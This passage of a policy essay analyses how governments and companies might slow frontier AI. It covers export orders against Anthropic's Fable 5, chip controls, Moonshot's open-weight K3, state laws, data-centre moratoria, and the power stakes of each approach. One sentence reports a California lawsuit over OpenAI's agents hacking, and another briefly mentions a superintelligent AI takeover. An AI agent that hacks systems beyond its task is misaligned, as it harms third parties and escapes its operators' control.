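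Commerce could reply that a user can extract a model's abilities through distillation. But people can also, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from a compiled program, and the regulations still don't treat giving the compiled program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument, that some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology, for example if they help someone build a cyber weapon. That would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters couldn't block them.

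The weights would have been easier to control. In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time. The Trump administration rescinded that framework in May, before its main obligations took effect (*Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). Fable 5's weights also never left Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would have applied to some of the company's staff but not to its customers. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that members didn't think existing law covered such access.

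The company Legion LegalTech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so judges had little reason to settle the question quickly.

Even a doubtful order works if the company obeys it, and Anthropic complied within hours despite disagreeing publicly. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) warned that applying the same standard to the whole industry would essentially halt new frontier releases. Anthropic meant this as a criticism, but an advocate of a pause might take it to mean that governments already have a tool for stopping releases. Such orders would still leave developers free to train new models and use them internally, and would be laborious to enforce. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns businesses that their own software may pass requests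 from foreign staff to a restricted model without anyone noticing.

### Chip controls as a brake on followers

The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and also restricts sales of the machines that make them. If these controls work, they should slow the followers more than the leaders.

Chinese developers have found several ways to get compute despite US export controls. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on the H800, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the early controls, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). Other companies rented chips abroad. The controls work only if officials can check who uses a chip after its sale, notice when someone diverts it through a third country, and keep restricted companies out of cloud services. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026)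 points out that the controls provide none of these abilities.

The American government then loosened the rules. In January 2026 it stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not the newest, and began to consider them case by case. By 11 May it had approved 879,868 H200s and similar AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The companies had asked for over 3.4 million. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the official in charge of export controls pressed staff to speed up the approvals.

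Tencent and its subsidiaries alone got approval for 150,000 H200s. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so that many could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about eleven weeks. A run of that size would reach the highest ceiling in any of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared. But Nvidia says it shipped only limited quantities, and in November it stopped shipping H200s to China.

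Also in November, Commerce tried to close the rental route. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (CyberScoop, 2026) reports that a new rule makes exporters and data centres check who owns and controls their customers. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees a higher risk of diversion. The White House had claimed in July that Moonshot used restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand. Since November 2023, companies headquartered in China have needed a licence even for chips they use elsewhere. That should have closed a related loophole, but Commerce's export-control bureau, BIS, still had to clarify the requirement in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

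The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers somewhat. Moonshot ran short of compute within days of unveiling K3, and Lambert's account of the gap in chips per researcher also supports this. But nobody can observe what the capability lag would have been without the controls, and Moonshot still released K3.1 Pro only 64 days behind the frontier despite them.

Stout cites a study that found a 2007 American export rule reduced imports of the targeted goods in the short term, but also led the affected Chinese firms and their suppliers to spend more on research and file more patents in the restricted technologies. If AI chips follow the same pattern, export controls on them will delay China, but the delay will shrink as Chinese chipmakers improve.

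That time could matter a good deal to an enforced pause. By Gan's formula, if a follower is three months behind, an agreement can start only if the follower has at most about 11% of the leader's compute, and chip controls are the main existing way to keep followers below such a limit. But tighter controls could also make Chinese developers more eager to publish their models' weights, even as they make those models weaker. A shortage of chips may be one of Moonshot's reasons for publishing its weights, and Ball describes China's open-weight strategy as partly "an unintended byproduct of US export controls".

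### Why a published file is harder to control

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* notes that chip controls can slow the training of the next open model but can't stop a Chinese developer from publishing one it has already trained. On 22 July, after the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, Trump's Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened penalties, saying that sanctions and Entity List designations were "on the table". Moonshot published K3's weights five days later.

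The table draws on Stout's review of the legal options and shows what each would leave untouched.

| Measure | What it could stop | What it would leave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entity List designation | Unlicensed American exports of controlled goods, software and technology to Moonshot | Americans downloading Moonshot's weights |
| Export control on the weights | Very little, since the regulations generally exclude freely published software | Almost all copies, including those already in China |
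| Emergency sanctions | Payments to Moonshot and other business with it | Probably the file itself |
| Ban on government purchases | Use by federal agencies | Private use |
| Order against a risky foreign supplier, like the one against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky | Moonshot's commercial services in the United States | Copies that people run themselves |

Emergency sanctions, which sound like the most powerful option, may not cover model weights. They rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president block dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. Congress exempted "informational materials", such as books and films, so that presidents couldn't use sanctions to stop the exchange of ideas. In 2020, courts relied partly on this exemption to block the first Trump administration's restrictions on the video app TikTok. The government could argue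 that the exemption doesn't cover weights, because no human can read them and they function as part of a machine. Courts do not appear to have ruled on this argument.

Congress could avoid the problem by passing a new law, as it did with TikTok in 2024. That law barred app stores and hosting companies from distributing the app while a Chinese company controlled it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. A similar law could stop American cloud companies from selling access to K3 and Hugging Face from offering it for download.

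Most American businesses would obey a ban, and they are the customers that closed developers lose to free models. A ban would therefore remove much of the price pressure that the open-weight route to slowing AI depends on. A criminal who wanted K3 for hacking could still download it from a server abroad, so the ban would protect OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue more than it would prevent misuse.

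Stout would rather have American developers police access to their own models, because they can see suspicious accounts and payments long before a regulator could. This might slow trailing developers that rely on distillation, but it does nothing about weights already published. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* notes that American regulators have no direct control over a Chinese developer's release. China's government has power over Moonshot, but it can't recall copies held in other countries.

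### The encryption controls of the 1990s

Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher whom Kahn quotes, compared the Fable order with American limits on encryption exports in the 1990s and said such efforts have generally failed. The encryption controls did not stop a free program from spreading, but for several years they weakened the products companies sold.

The United States classed strong encryption as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal authorities investigated Zimmermann for about three years and closed the case in 1996 without bringing charges. The controls didn't cover printed books, so supporters printed the source code of a later version of PGP as books. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of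 pages of it and rebuilt the program.

Companies with products to sell, by contrast, complied with the export controls. Netscape's web browser used 128-bit encryption keys in the United States and 40-bit keys abroad. A 40-bit key has only about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher took eight days to find one by trying them on borrowed computers. Many people outside the United States therefore used weak encryption even though a strong program was available for free. The government dropped most of the controls in 2000, under pressure from the software industry and from lawsuits arguing that computer code is protected speech.

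Fable 5 was in Netscape's position, and K3 is in PGP's. But PGP ran on an ordinary home computer, while K3 needs a cluster of AI chips. A government that controls chips therefore has some power over the people who run the largest open models, a power it never had over PGP's users. That power is smaller for open models that fit on a laptop, and it will shrink for models like K3 as hardware gets cheaper.

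Secrecy also works better for AI than it did for encryption. Mathematicians outside the United States already knew how to build strong encryption, so American controls kept little from them, but nobody can reconstruct a frontier model's weights from a textbook. Keeping the weights private delays other developers until they can train an equally good model, unless the weights are published first.

### State laws and a court test

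California, New York and Illinois have passed laws regulating frontier AI developers. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describe the main duties.

| State | In force | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California (SB 53) | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents within 15 days |
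| New York (RAISE Act) | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

These acts require developers to disclose more, but not to get a licence before training or releasing a model. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, about what Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A developer could delay a model to avoid a bad audit or an embarrassing report, and investigators could use the reports in later cases. California has also sued OpenAI over its agents' hacking last summer, according to CyberScoop. A lawsuit can make a developer more careful with its next release, but only after the harm has occurred.

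California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required them to be able to shut down the copies they controlled. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

The sponsors of the three state acts, who had gone further than any other legislators in regulating frontier AI, don't think their laws are enough. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called for voluntary restraint, asking developers to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify. They said AI would probably advance faster than governments could act.

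A federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would let the government block a model, but only after showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026). Evaluators wouldn't need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws, though Anthropic has said it will rewrite that part.

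This test is much stricter than the one Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in June. He wanted the government to be able to block a model if an outside assessment found "unacceptable risks", with safeguards against political favouritism. A model could be unacceptably risky for months before anyone could prove that a catastrophe was imminent. A pause has to start in that period to leave time for safety work.

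The court test would also have made the June order much harder to impose. Commerce gave Anthropic no written details of its concern, and Anthropic could have shown a judge that weaker models did the same thing. Such a test makes arbitrary orders less likely, but it also prevents the government from acting on a well-founded suspicion. A compromise would let the government immediately delay a release for a few weeks, but require it to persuade a court before extending the delay. The initial delay would have covered the 19 days that Commerce and Anthropic needed to reach an agreement.

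### Moratoria on data centres

A ban on new data centres is easier to enforce than a limit on training, because inspectors only have to check whether anyone is building one. Most of these bans come from worries about electricity, water and noise. The city of St. Charles in Missouri adopted a one-year ban in August 2025, and Senator Sanders called for a national moratorium that December. Sacks listed data-centre bans among the policies he thought could cause the United States to lose the AI race.

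Local bans mostly move construction elsewhere. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and did not reopen applications until 2022. Developers instead built in Johor, just across the border in Malaysia. Malaysia is now one of the five countries where the US Commerce Department fears companies may divert American chips, so one government's ban can make another's chip controls harder to enforce.

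A single ban also has a limited effect because so much is being built worldwide. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, $1 trillion a year would pay for about 26 gigawatts of new data centres. Blocking a one-gigawatt site would remove about 4% of that capacity, even if the developer found nowhere else to build.

A moratorium that covered every major country would do more, but compute would still grow, because owners could replace old chips in existing buildings. If power use stayed constant and new chips did 40% more work per watt each year, total compute would double about every two years, compared with every six months in Gan's model. A joint pause could therefore last much longer before the response window became too short. As with Buterin's proposed cut, though, frontier developers could keep training by outbidding other users for the existing chips.

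A construction moratorium meant to slow AI would also have to start early. A ban in December 2026 would leave developers with everything they had already built, and its effect would grow only over time, as they went without the buildings they would otherwise have opened.

### A safe harbour in exchange for open weights

Governments can also use the law to encourage open releases. American developers want protection from antitrust liability (a "safe harbour") when they cooperate against security threats such as the theft and distillation of their models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes granting this protection, but requiring any developer that uses it to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. The protection would not cover harm that the models cause.

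The bargain could also remove the legal risk that discourages coordinated pauses, but only if Congress explicitly extended the safe harbour to agreements about the pace of development. Cooperation only against distillation would slow followers and protect the leaders' profits.

The effect of the open releases would depend on the length of the delay. A developer that published its models after 18 months would put little pressure on its own newest product, and Chinese developers would probably have released something better by then. A three-month delay would put much more pressure on closed models but give evaluators less time to find dangers.

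The Manhattan Institute wants to keep the United States at the frontier and stop China from dominating open models, so it would probably choose a schedule that doesn't hurt American developers much. The evaluation before each release is the proposal's most useful feature for safety.

### Which controls have held

Governments have had most success with services whose providers they can pressure. Commerce shut off Fable 5 in a few hours because Anthropic had American staff, federal contracts and a stock-market flotation to protect. It had no such leverage over Moonshot, which kept publishing after Bessent's threat. Forcing American services offline can also make open-weight models more attractive. Axios lists regulatory uncertainty among the reasons for businesses' growing interest in them, and a business that runs its own copy won't lose access if the government orders its supplier to shut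 down a service.

Chip controls have made advanced chips scarcer in China, but rentals and licences granted by the government that imposed the controls have weakened them. Data-centre bans work where they apply but have had little effect on the world's total compute. Governments have found no way to recover model weights once they are published, though controlling chips can limit who runs the largest models.

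An enforced pause would require control over training, but no government is known to have ordered a developer to stop a frontier training run. Anthropic's American staff could have kept training its successor to Fable 5 throughout the 19 days. The state acts don't authorise an order to stop training, and Anthropic's draft bill would allow one only after a court found that catastrophe was imminent.

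## Who gains and loses power under each route

A government that could stop a frontier training run would also decide which runs may continue. Each way of slowing AI gives somebody this kind of power, while an unchecked race gives power to whoever is winning. The table lists the main gains and losses. Much of it rests on argument rather than evidence, because nobody has tried an enforced pause and the voluntary pauses have been short.

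| Group | Open-weight route | Voluntary restraint | Enforced pause | Support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leading developers | Lose customers and pricing power | Lose part of their lead but may help write the rules | Can't sell better models but can keep selling current ones | Some revenue data, otherwise argument |
| Smaller developers | Gain models to build on but face free rivals | Can catch up but may face costly standards | Can reach the ceiling but not pass it | Argument |
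| Chip and cloud companies | Gain customers for hosting | Lose little | Lose sales if governments cap chip production | Hosting data, otherwise argument |
| US government | Loses control over which models people can use | Depends on the companies' goodwill | Gains a veto but must accept inspections | The June order against Anthropic, otherwise argument |
| Chinese government | Gains foreign users but can't cut them off | Gains time to catch up if only American companies slow down | Gains a veto but may be left with fewer chips | Download data, otherwise argument |
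| Other states | Gain models that no foreign government can switch off | Have little say | Become safer if the pause works but have little say | Data on who owns compute, otherwise argument |
| Ordinary users | Gain lower prices and a choice of supplier | Wait longer for better models | Keep today's models | Price data, otherwise argument |
| Attackers | Gain tools that nobody can withdraw | Wait longer for better tools | Keep the tools already published | Tests of models |
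| Defenders | Gain the same tools as attackers | Gain time | Gain more time | Mostly argument |

### The case that free models spread control

In an August 2026 essay, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten argues that an AI can truly belong to its user only if its weights are open, and that if AI becomes central to the economy, open weights could determine whether people live as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) similarly warns of a "digital feudalism" in which workers and small businesses rent their tools from a handful of companies.

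Microsoft's July 2026 industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, makes a commercial case for open weights. It argues that a business running its own copy of a model can keep its data private, adapt the model to its work, and keep what it has built if a supplier changes its terms. The letter also describes a few closed models as single points of failure, because they could be breached or fail in ways that outsiders can't detect.

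These arguments apply most strongly to organisations that can run a good model, and few can run one as large as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

### What it takes to run Kimi K3

Engineers who got K3 working in its first days used between 8 and 32 chips, fewer than the 64 that Moonshot recommends. The number needed depends mainly on memory. K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token, but it uses different ones each time, so the chips normally have to hold all 1,560 gigabytes of weights.

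The estimates come from *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the makers of vLLM, a popular program for running models; the chipmaker AMD (2026); a user's report, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*; and a test by the cloud company Hyperstack, *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026).

| Chip | Number needed or used | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia B300 | 8, with little memory to spare | vLLM |
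| AMD MI355X | 8 | AMD |
| Nvidia B200 | 16 | vLLM |
| Nvidia H200 | 16 | User's report |
| Nvidia H100 | 32 | Hyperstack |

Twenty H100s could hold K3's weights, but running the model takes 32 because the software has to split its layers evenly, which works only with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 chips. Hyperstack priced 32 H100s at $64 an hour, or about $560,000 a year, on the spot market, where the owner can take the chips back at short notice. Buying them would cost about $1 million at 2025 prices.

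A university or a medium-sized company could afford this, but it would need many users to justify the expense. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens. To match that price, ignoring what customers pay for input, the H100 cluster would have to produce about 1,200 tokens a second around the clock. Hyperstack's server could handle up to 49 requests at once. With all 49 running, it would have to produce about 24 tokens a second for each.

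A single user would leave most of the cluster's capacity unused. On 16 newer chips, vLLM's team measured 118 tokens a second for one user, and 370 with a technique that predicts several tokens ahead. If the $64-an-hour cluster produced 118 tokens a second, its output would cost about $150 per million tokens, ten times Moonshot's price.

A patient user could avoid AI chips almost entirely by keeping the weights in ordinary server memory. Running K3 requires reading about 58 gigabytes of weights per token. A server that reads 400 gigabytes a second could therefore produce at most seven tokens a second, and a task of 100,000 tokens would take at least four hours. That is too slow for most businesses but might suit someone who wants to work unobserved, including a criminal.

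### Whether power moves to the owners of compute

Most people still rent access to K3, and analysts cited by Outlook Business also expect few users to run it on their own hardware. But several companies host K3, so a customer who dislikes one host can use the same model through another. Open weights therefore give most users more bargaining power, but these users still depend on hosts, which can raise prices or read their prompts. People who want their own model can run a smaller one on a good graphics card, if they accept that it may be up to a year behind the frontier.

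Some of the power that closed developers lose goes to the companies that host free models, many of which signed the industry letter. The letter asks policymakers to expand access to compute for startups and researchers. That would help people who can't afford clusters and would probably bring the signatories more business.

Moonshot has also kept some power over the hosts through K3's licence. Interconnected points out that almost every cloud platform that resells models is large enough to need a separate agreement with Moonshot. In *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3*, The Next Web expects data access to be the hardest point, since business customers will want to know how much of their prompts a Chinese company can see.

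Compute matters even more for training a model than for running one. Alexander says he objected to OpenAI's original plan, in 2016, to be open because he expected that anyone with an advanced model could become a frontier developer. He writes that people today can use a published model but can't improve on it. This slightly overstates the limit, since companies do adapt open models, but few could afford to train K3's successor. Publishing weights therefore spreads the use of AI much more widely than control over future models.

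### Ball's warning about state provision

Dean Ball of OpenAI thinks open-weight models would eventually put the state in charge. In the July post on K3, he wrote that a world dominated by open weights could end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as "digital public infrastructure". He called this a dystopian hellscape. BuzzMachine's *AI Communism*, a mocking reply, quotes him as adding that every advocate of open weights he has met ultimately concedes the point.

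The reasoning follows from Ball's view that free models deter investment. If private investors leave, only governments will still pay for training.

Stout, who defends open weights, doesn't concede the point. In economics, a public good is something people can use without leaving less for others and can't easily be stopped from using. The state doesn't have to supply it. Open-source software is a public good supplied by companies and volunteers, although volunteers can't train a frontier model in their spare time.

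*If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) agrees with Ball that open AI needs the state, but welcomes the state's involvement. The paper argues that open models won't spread access the way open software did unless public institutions step in. One reason is that a closed developer can use its customers' questions and ratings to improve its next model, while the same data from open models are scattered among the organisations that run them.

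Moonshot's licence suggests a way private companies could keep funding open-weight models. If American cloud companies sold $1 billion worth of K3 a year and gave Moonshot 30%, it would receive $300 million, roughly enough to cover a very expensive final training run but not the experiments and staff as well. Charging a licence fee also answers Ball only by making the model less open.

Ball's argument has another gap, because a government that pays for a model doesn't necessarily control how people use it. If the government pays for training and publishes the weights, other companies can host the model, and people who distrust the government's service can go elsewhere. The dystopia requires the government to run the only service, where it could read people's questions and refuse to answer them, and that monopoly is harder to maintain when the weights are free.

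Governments can already control private companies' closed models, as the US Commerce Department showed in June. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* objects that the White House makes such decisions without clear rules, and notes that Trump's supporters would dislike a Democratic president having the same discretion. Ball guessed in an earlier interview with Interconnects that growing government control would be "profoundly good for open weight AI" in the long run.

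### Attackers and defenders

Even supporters of open weights, such as AI Frontiers, accept that people can strip a published model's safeguards and that its developer may be unable to withdraw it. Supporters and critics disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more.

According to the industry letter, attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models that are about as good. Stout argues that open models may be the only affordable way to protect billions of devices, for example by detecting phishing emails and checking activity logs on each one. Protecting a billion devices would cost $2.4 trillion a year at $200 a month each, the price of a top subscription to a closed model. That comparison is unfair because closed developers also sell much cheaper models. A phishing filter on a phone would also have to be small, so governments could restrict open models near the frontier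 without taking away such filters.

Defenders get the most from open weights when attackers would otherwise have better tools. A closed developer can give selected defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, but the developer then chooses whom to protect. Publishing the weights gives everyone the same model on the same day, including hospitals, small businesses and criminals. Criminals can use it at once, but a hospital may need months to find someone to run it and repair its systems.

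AI Frontiers said in August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. K3's results in the British and American tests show that this is no longer true for hacking.

The people who benefit from a free model are often not the ones it harms. A company might save thousands of dollars by switching to K3, while a hospital that never used it loses its records to a criminal who did. AI Frontiers opposes making developers broadly liable for what others do with their models, because developers of open models can't monitor users. But without such liability, the victim can claim only from an insurer or from an attacker who is hard to find. Liability would shift some of the victim's losses to the developer, which might then stop publishing its best models.

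Alexander expects open models to do a good deal of damage but still opposes banning them early. He thinks the public hates preparing for disasters but reacts strongly after a small one, so he argues that safety advocates should save their political influence for dangers that would give no useful warning, such as a takeover by superintelligent AI. If criminals use open models to steal billions of dollars, he expects governments to ban the models before anything worse happens.

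This plan's weakness is that a ban can't recall the model that caused the alarm, so waiting is safe only if society can tolerate the strongest model published before the ban.

Alexander applies the same reasoning to biological weapons. He argues that AI will double the effectiveness of an attack before it multiplies it by a thousand, so a small attack should come first and prompt governments to act. He admits that attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that this warning might never come. Suppose someone makes a serious attempt every two years on average, and AI takes one year to go from doubling the effectiveness of attacks to multiplying it by a thousand. The chance of no attempt in that year is about 61%. If AI also made attempts four times as common, that chance would fall to about 14%. Alexander does expect more attempts, and thinks that hacking alone would alarm people enough.

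In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues tested how much AI helps beginners by randomly assigning 153 novices to do biology tasks in a real laboratory with access to either AI models or only the internet. Four of the 77 people in the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet-only group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

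This is reassuring about mid-2025 models in the hands of novices, but less so about open models today. With so few successes, the trial had less than an even chance of detecting a true doubling of the success rate, which Alexander treats as an early warning. We can also infer little from the results about how much AI would help a trained biologist. K3 is about as good as the best closed models of April 2026, so it is considerably stronger than the models in the trial.

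Under an enforced pause, attackers would keep every model already published, but defenders would have time to repair their systems before stronger models arrived. Voluntary restraint would give defenders less time, and only if open-weight developers also held back.

### Smaller developers and the cartel objection

Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian developer Cohere, responded the day after Amodei's call to pace frontier AI development. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few dominant companies writing them and setting the speed of progress under an exemption from competition law, an arrangement he calls a cartel.

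The essay gives two precedents. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission officially recognised three bond-rating firms without publishing criteria for others to qualify. There were still only three 25 years later, and they later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. In 1985 European carmakers won an exemption that let them control who sold and serviced their cars, on the grounds that cars were complex and safety-critical.

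The rating firms are a good warning about evaluators, especially since the companies they rated were paying them. Neither precedent fits a limit on training as well, because the rating firms and carmakers gained power over others without accepting a limit on their own products, whereas a limit on frontier training would bind the leaders first. Cohere could keep improving its models until it reached the limit. Compulsory tests and audits are a bigger threat to it, because they can cost a small company nearly as much as a large one.

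The leaders could still profit from a slowdown. Suppose two closed developers have equally good models, and each plans to spend $150 per customer on the same upgrade. If both build it, competition may keep them from raising prices, so each loses $150 per customer. If they agree not to build it, each saves the money, customers get a worse product, and outsiders can't tell the agreement from a pause for safety.

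Such agreements are suspect under competition law for this reason. A society of engineers once banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the US Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978. One expert cites the case in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a poll of competition lawyers and economists by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby. Most respondents opposed a special exemption for AI safety but thought official guidance would help. The Justice Department could, for example, review a proposed agreement and tell the companies whether it intended to challenge it. Another expert preferred ordinary regulation, arguing that the developers had already shown they wouldn't put safety first.

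Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in September for allegedly agreeing to slow AI. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements in support of slowing down. Rivals need such statements to trust each other, so even a failed lawsuit could make voluntary restraint harder. Felstead (2025) had warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of competition law might deter useful cooperation.

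Critics doubt the companies' motives for requesting an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The Trump administration described it as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

But a profitable cartel would be hard to maintain. *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely* (Hoffman, 2026) compares such a cartel to the oil exporters who limit production to raise prices. Hoffman thinks technology executives are too competitive for this and that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wants no part of it. Open-weight developers outside the agreement would also soon offer customers equally good models. Their competition makes a sincere pause harder to keep, but it also limits what companies could earn by using a pause to raise prices.

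A government could reduce the risk of a cartel by setting the limits itself. Similarly, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) suggests that governments and civil society help develop the common standards that AI executives proposed to the G7, and that the standards be enforceable. The leading companies would no longer decide alone, but they would still have influence because they know the most about their models.

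### Washington and Beijing

Chinese critics see American calls for a slowdown as a way to keep American companies ahead. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes the analyst Zhang Xiaorong, who says the leaders want to turn a short-term technical lead into lasting barriers. The article notes that Amodei's essay appeared the day after news of Anthropic's plans for a huge IPO, while the company was still buying enormous amounts of compute. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

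The charge has some basis. Amodei's essay argues that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous and supports chip export controls and stronger action against distillation. Even an equal speed limit would favour the leader. If the United States is six months ahead and both countries slow to half speed, China needs twelve months to reach where the United States is now. Amodei presents this as a reason for Americans to accept a limit. He compares such a limit to treaties that capped missile numbers but preserved each side's deterrent, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

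The weaker party may not accept such a deal for long. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five that the United States and Britain could each have. Japanese nationalists resented the ratio, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

A halt by American companies alone would help China catch up, so the Chinese accusation is much weaker against it. An enforced pause with a fixed ceiling would also let China draw level. But the United States already has more chips, so a low cap on chip production could preserve its advantage. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows such a cap. China would probably want looser export controls or a larger share of new chips in return for accepting one.

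Without a pause, China gains influence from its free model weights. Global Times cites a Hugging Face report in which Chinese models account for 41% of the platform's downloads, more than American ones. Downloads don't measure how many people depend on a model after trying it. Publishing the weights also means China gives up the kind of control that Washington used against Anthropic in June, because Beijing can't switch off a copy in Brazil. Stout thinks a larger risk for the United States is that foreign companies will build their systems around Chinese hardware and software.

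The United States can lose power in two ways. Palladium warns that free Chinese models will destroy American developers' incentive to invest and, with it, the country's military lead, but that effect on investment has been hard to find so far. The second loss is more direct. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* says the June order against Anthropic revealed that the government had a "kill switch" and gave Chinese open-weight developers a boost.

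### Other states

Most countries depend on foreign companies for their best AI. The United States and China hold 90% of the world's computing power, according to Epoch AI figures in Fortune (2026). Few prominent developers build large models elsewhere, the main ones being Cohere and the French company Mistral. Fortune also quotes a warning that a foreign supplier can revoke access. Cohere benefits from this fear because it sells itself as an alternative, but the June shutdown showed that the risk is real.

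Open weights help these countries more than any other group of states. If their share of the chips is a tenth, like their share of computing power, they have about two million frontier AI chips, enough for more than 60,000 clusters like Hyperstack's. They could run K3 widely without permission from Washington or Beijing. But those chips are spread across many governments and companies, and none could easily match the leaders' training runs. The countries would still depend on foreign suppliers for new chips.

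Under an enforced pause like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, smaller states would have to trust the United States and China to run it. They would be safer if the pause worked, but they would have little say over its limits or when it ended. Admitting some of them to the Executive Council would help, but if each new member also had a veto, it could become harder for the council to act.

### Monitoring and the power of whoever wins

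An enforced pause would give inspectors great power over data centres and researchers. A government could abuse this power to steal commercial secrets or harass a company it disliked.

The draft by Scher and colleagues exempts small clusters, so the monitoring would start with larger clusters rather than ordinary users, but that protection lasts only if governments keep respecting it. I think the fear is more reasonable for a pause of decades than for one of a few years, because a longer pause would have to control research and small clusters more tightly.

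Power can also become concentrated without an enforced pause. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, opposes letting Amodei and the industry set the pace, and notes that Anthropic is winning the race. But Karpf also calls a race between a handful of unregulated companies a recipe for the worst possible outcomes. In Gan's model, a country that develops AI while its rival pauses gets all the control. A company or government that won such a race could have more power than any inspector, and nobody would have agreed beforehand on limits to that power.

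## Public opinion and government positions

An enforced pause would require the American and Chinese governments to want one and American voters to accept its downsides. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but neither Donald Trump nor Xi Jinping has offered to slow it down.

### What Americans think of the pace

The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 US adults from NORC's randomly recruited panel between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of them thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Most of the rest thought the pace was about right. The interviews began twelve days after Amodei's September essay and in the same week as a US–China summit, so AI was in the news more than usual, which may have raised the 64% figure.

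Among Democrats, 76% chose "too fast", compared with 54% of Republicans. The margin of error is 2.9 percentage points for the whole sample, and would be about 5 points for each party if each made up a third of it. The gap between the parties is therefore too large for sampling error to explain, but the true share of Republicans who think so could be slightly below half.

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults consider it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half say the same about promoting innovation, so at least three in ten want both, and a pause could force them to choose between them. Slightly fewer say so about competing with China, Trump's main reason for not slowing down.

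Neither party has won much trust on AI. Labow reports that 31% approve of how Trump is handling it. When asked which party would do better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither.

### Disliking the pace and backing a law

Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may still oppose a particular law to slow it. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, for example, would put inspectors in data centres, could limit chip production, and allows attacks on other countries' AI projects as a last resort. If a quarter of the 64% who chose "too fast" rejected such a law because of its drawbacks, and nobody else backed it, support would be 48%.

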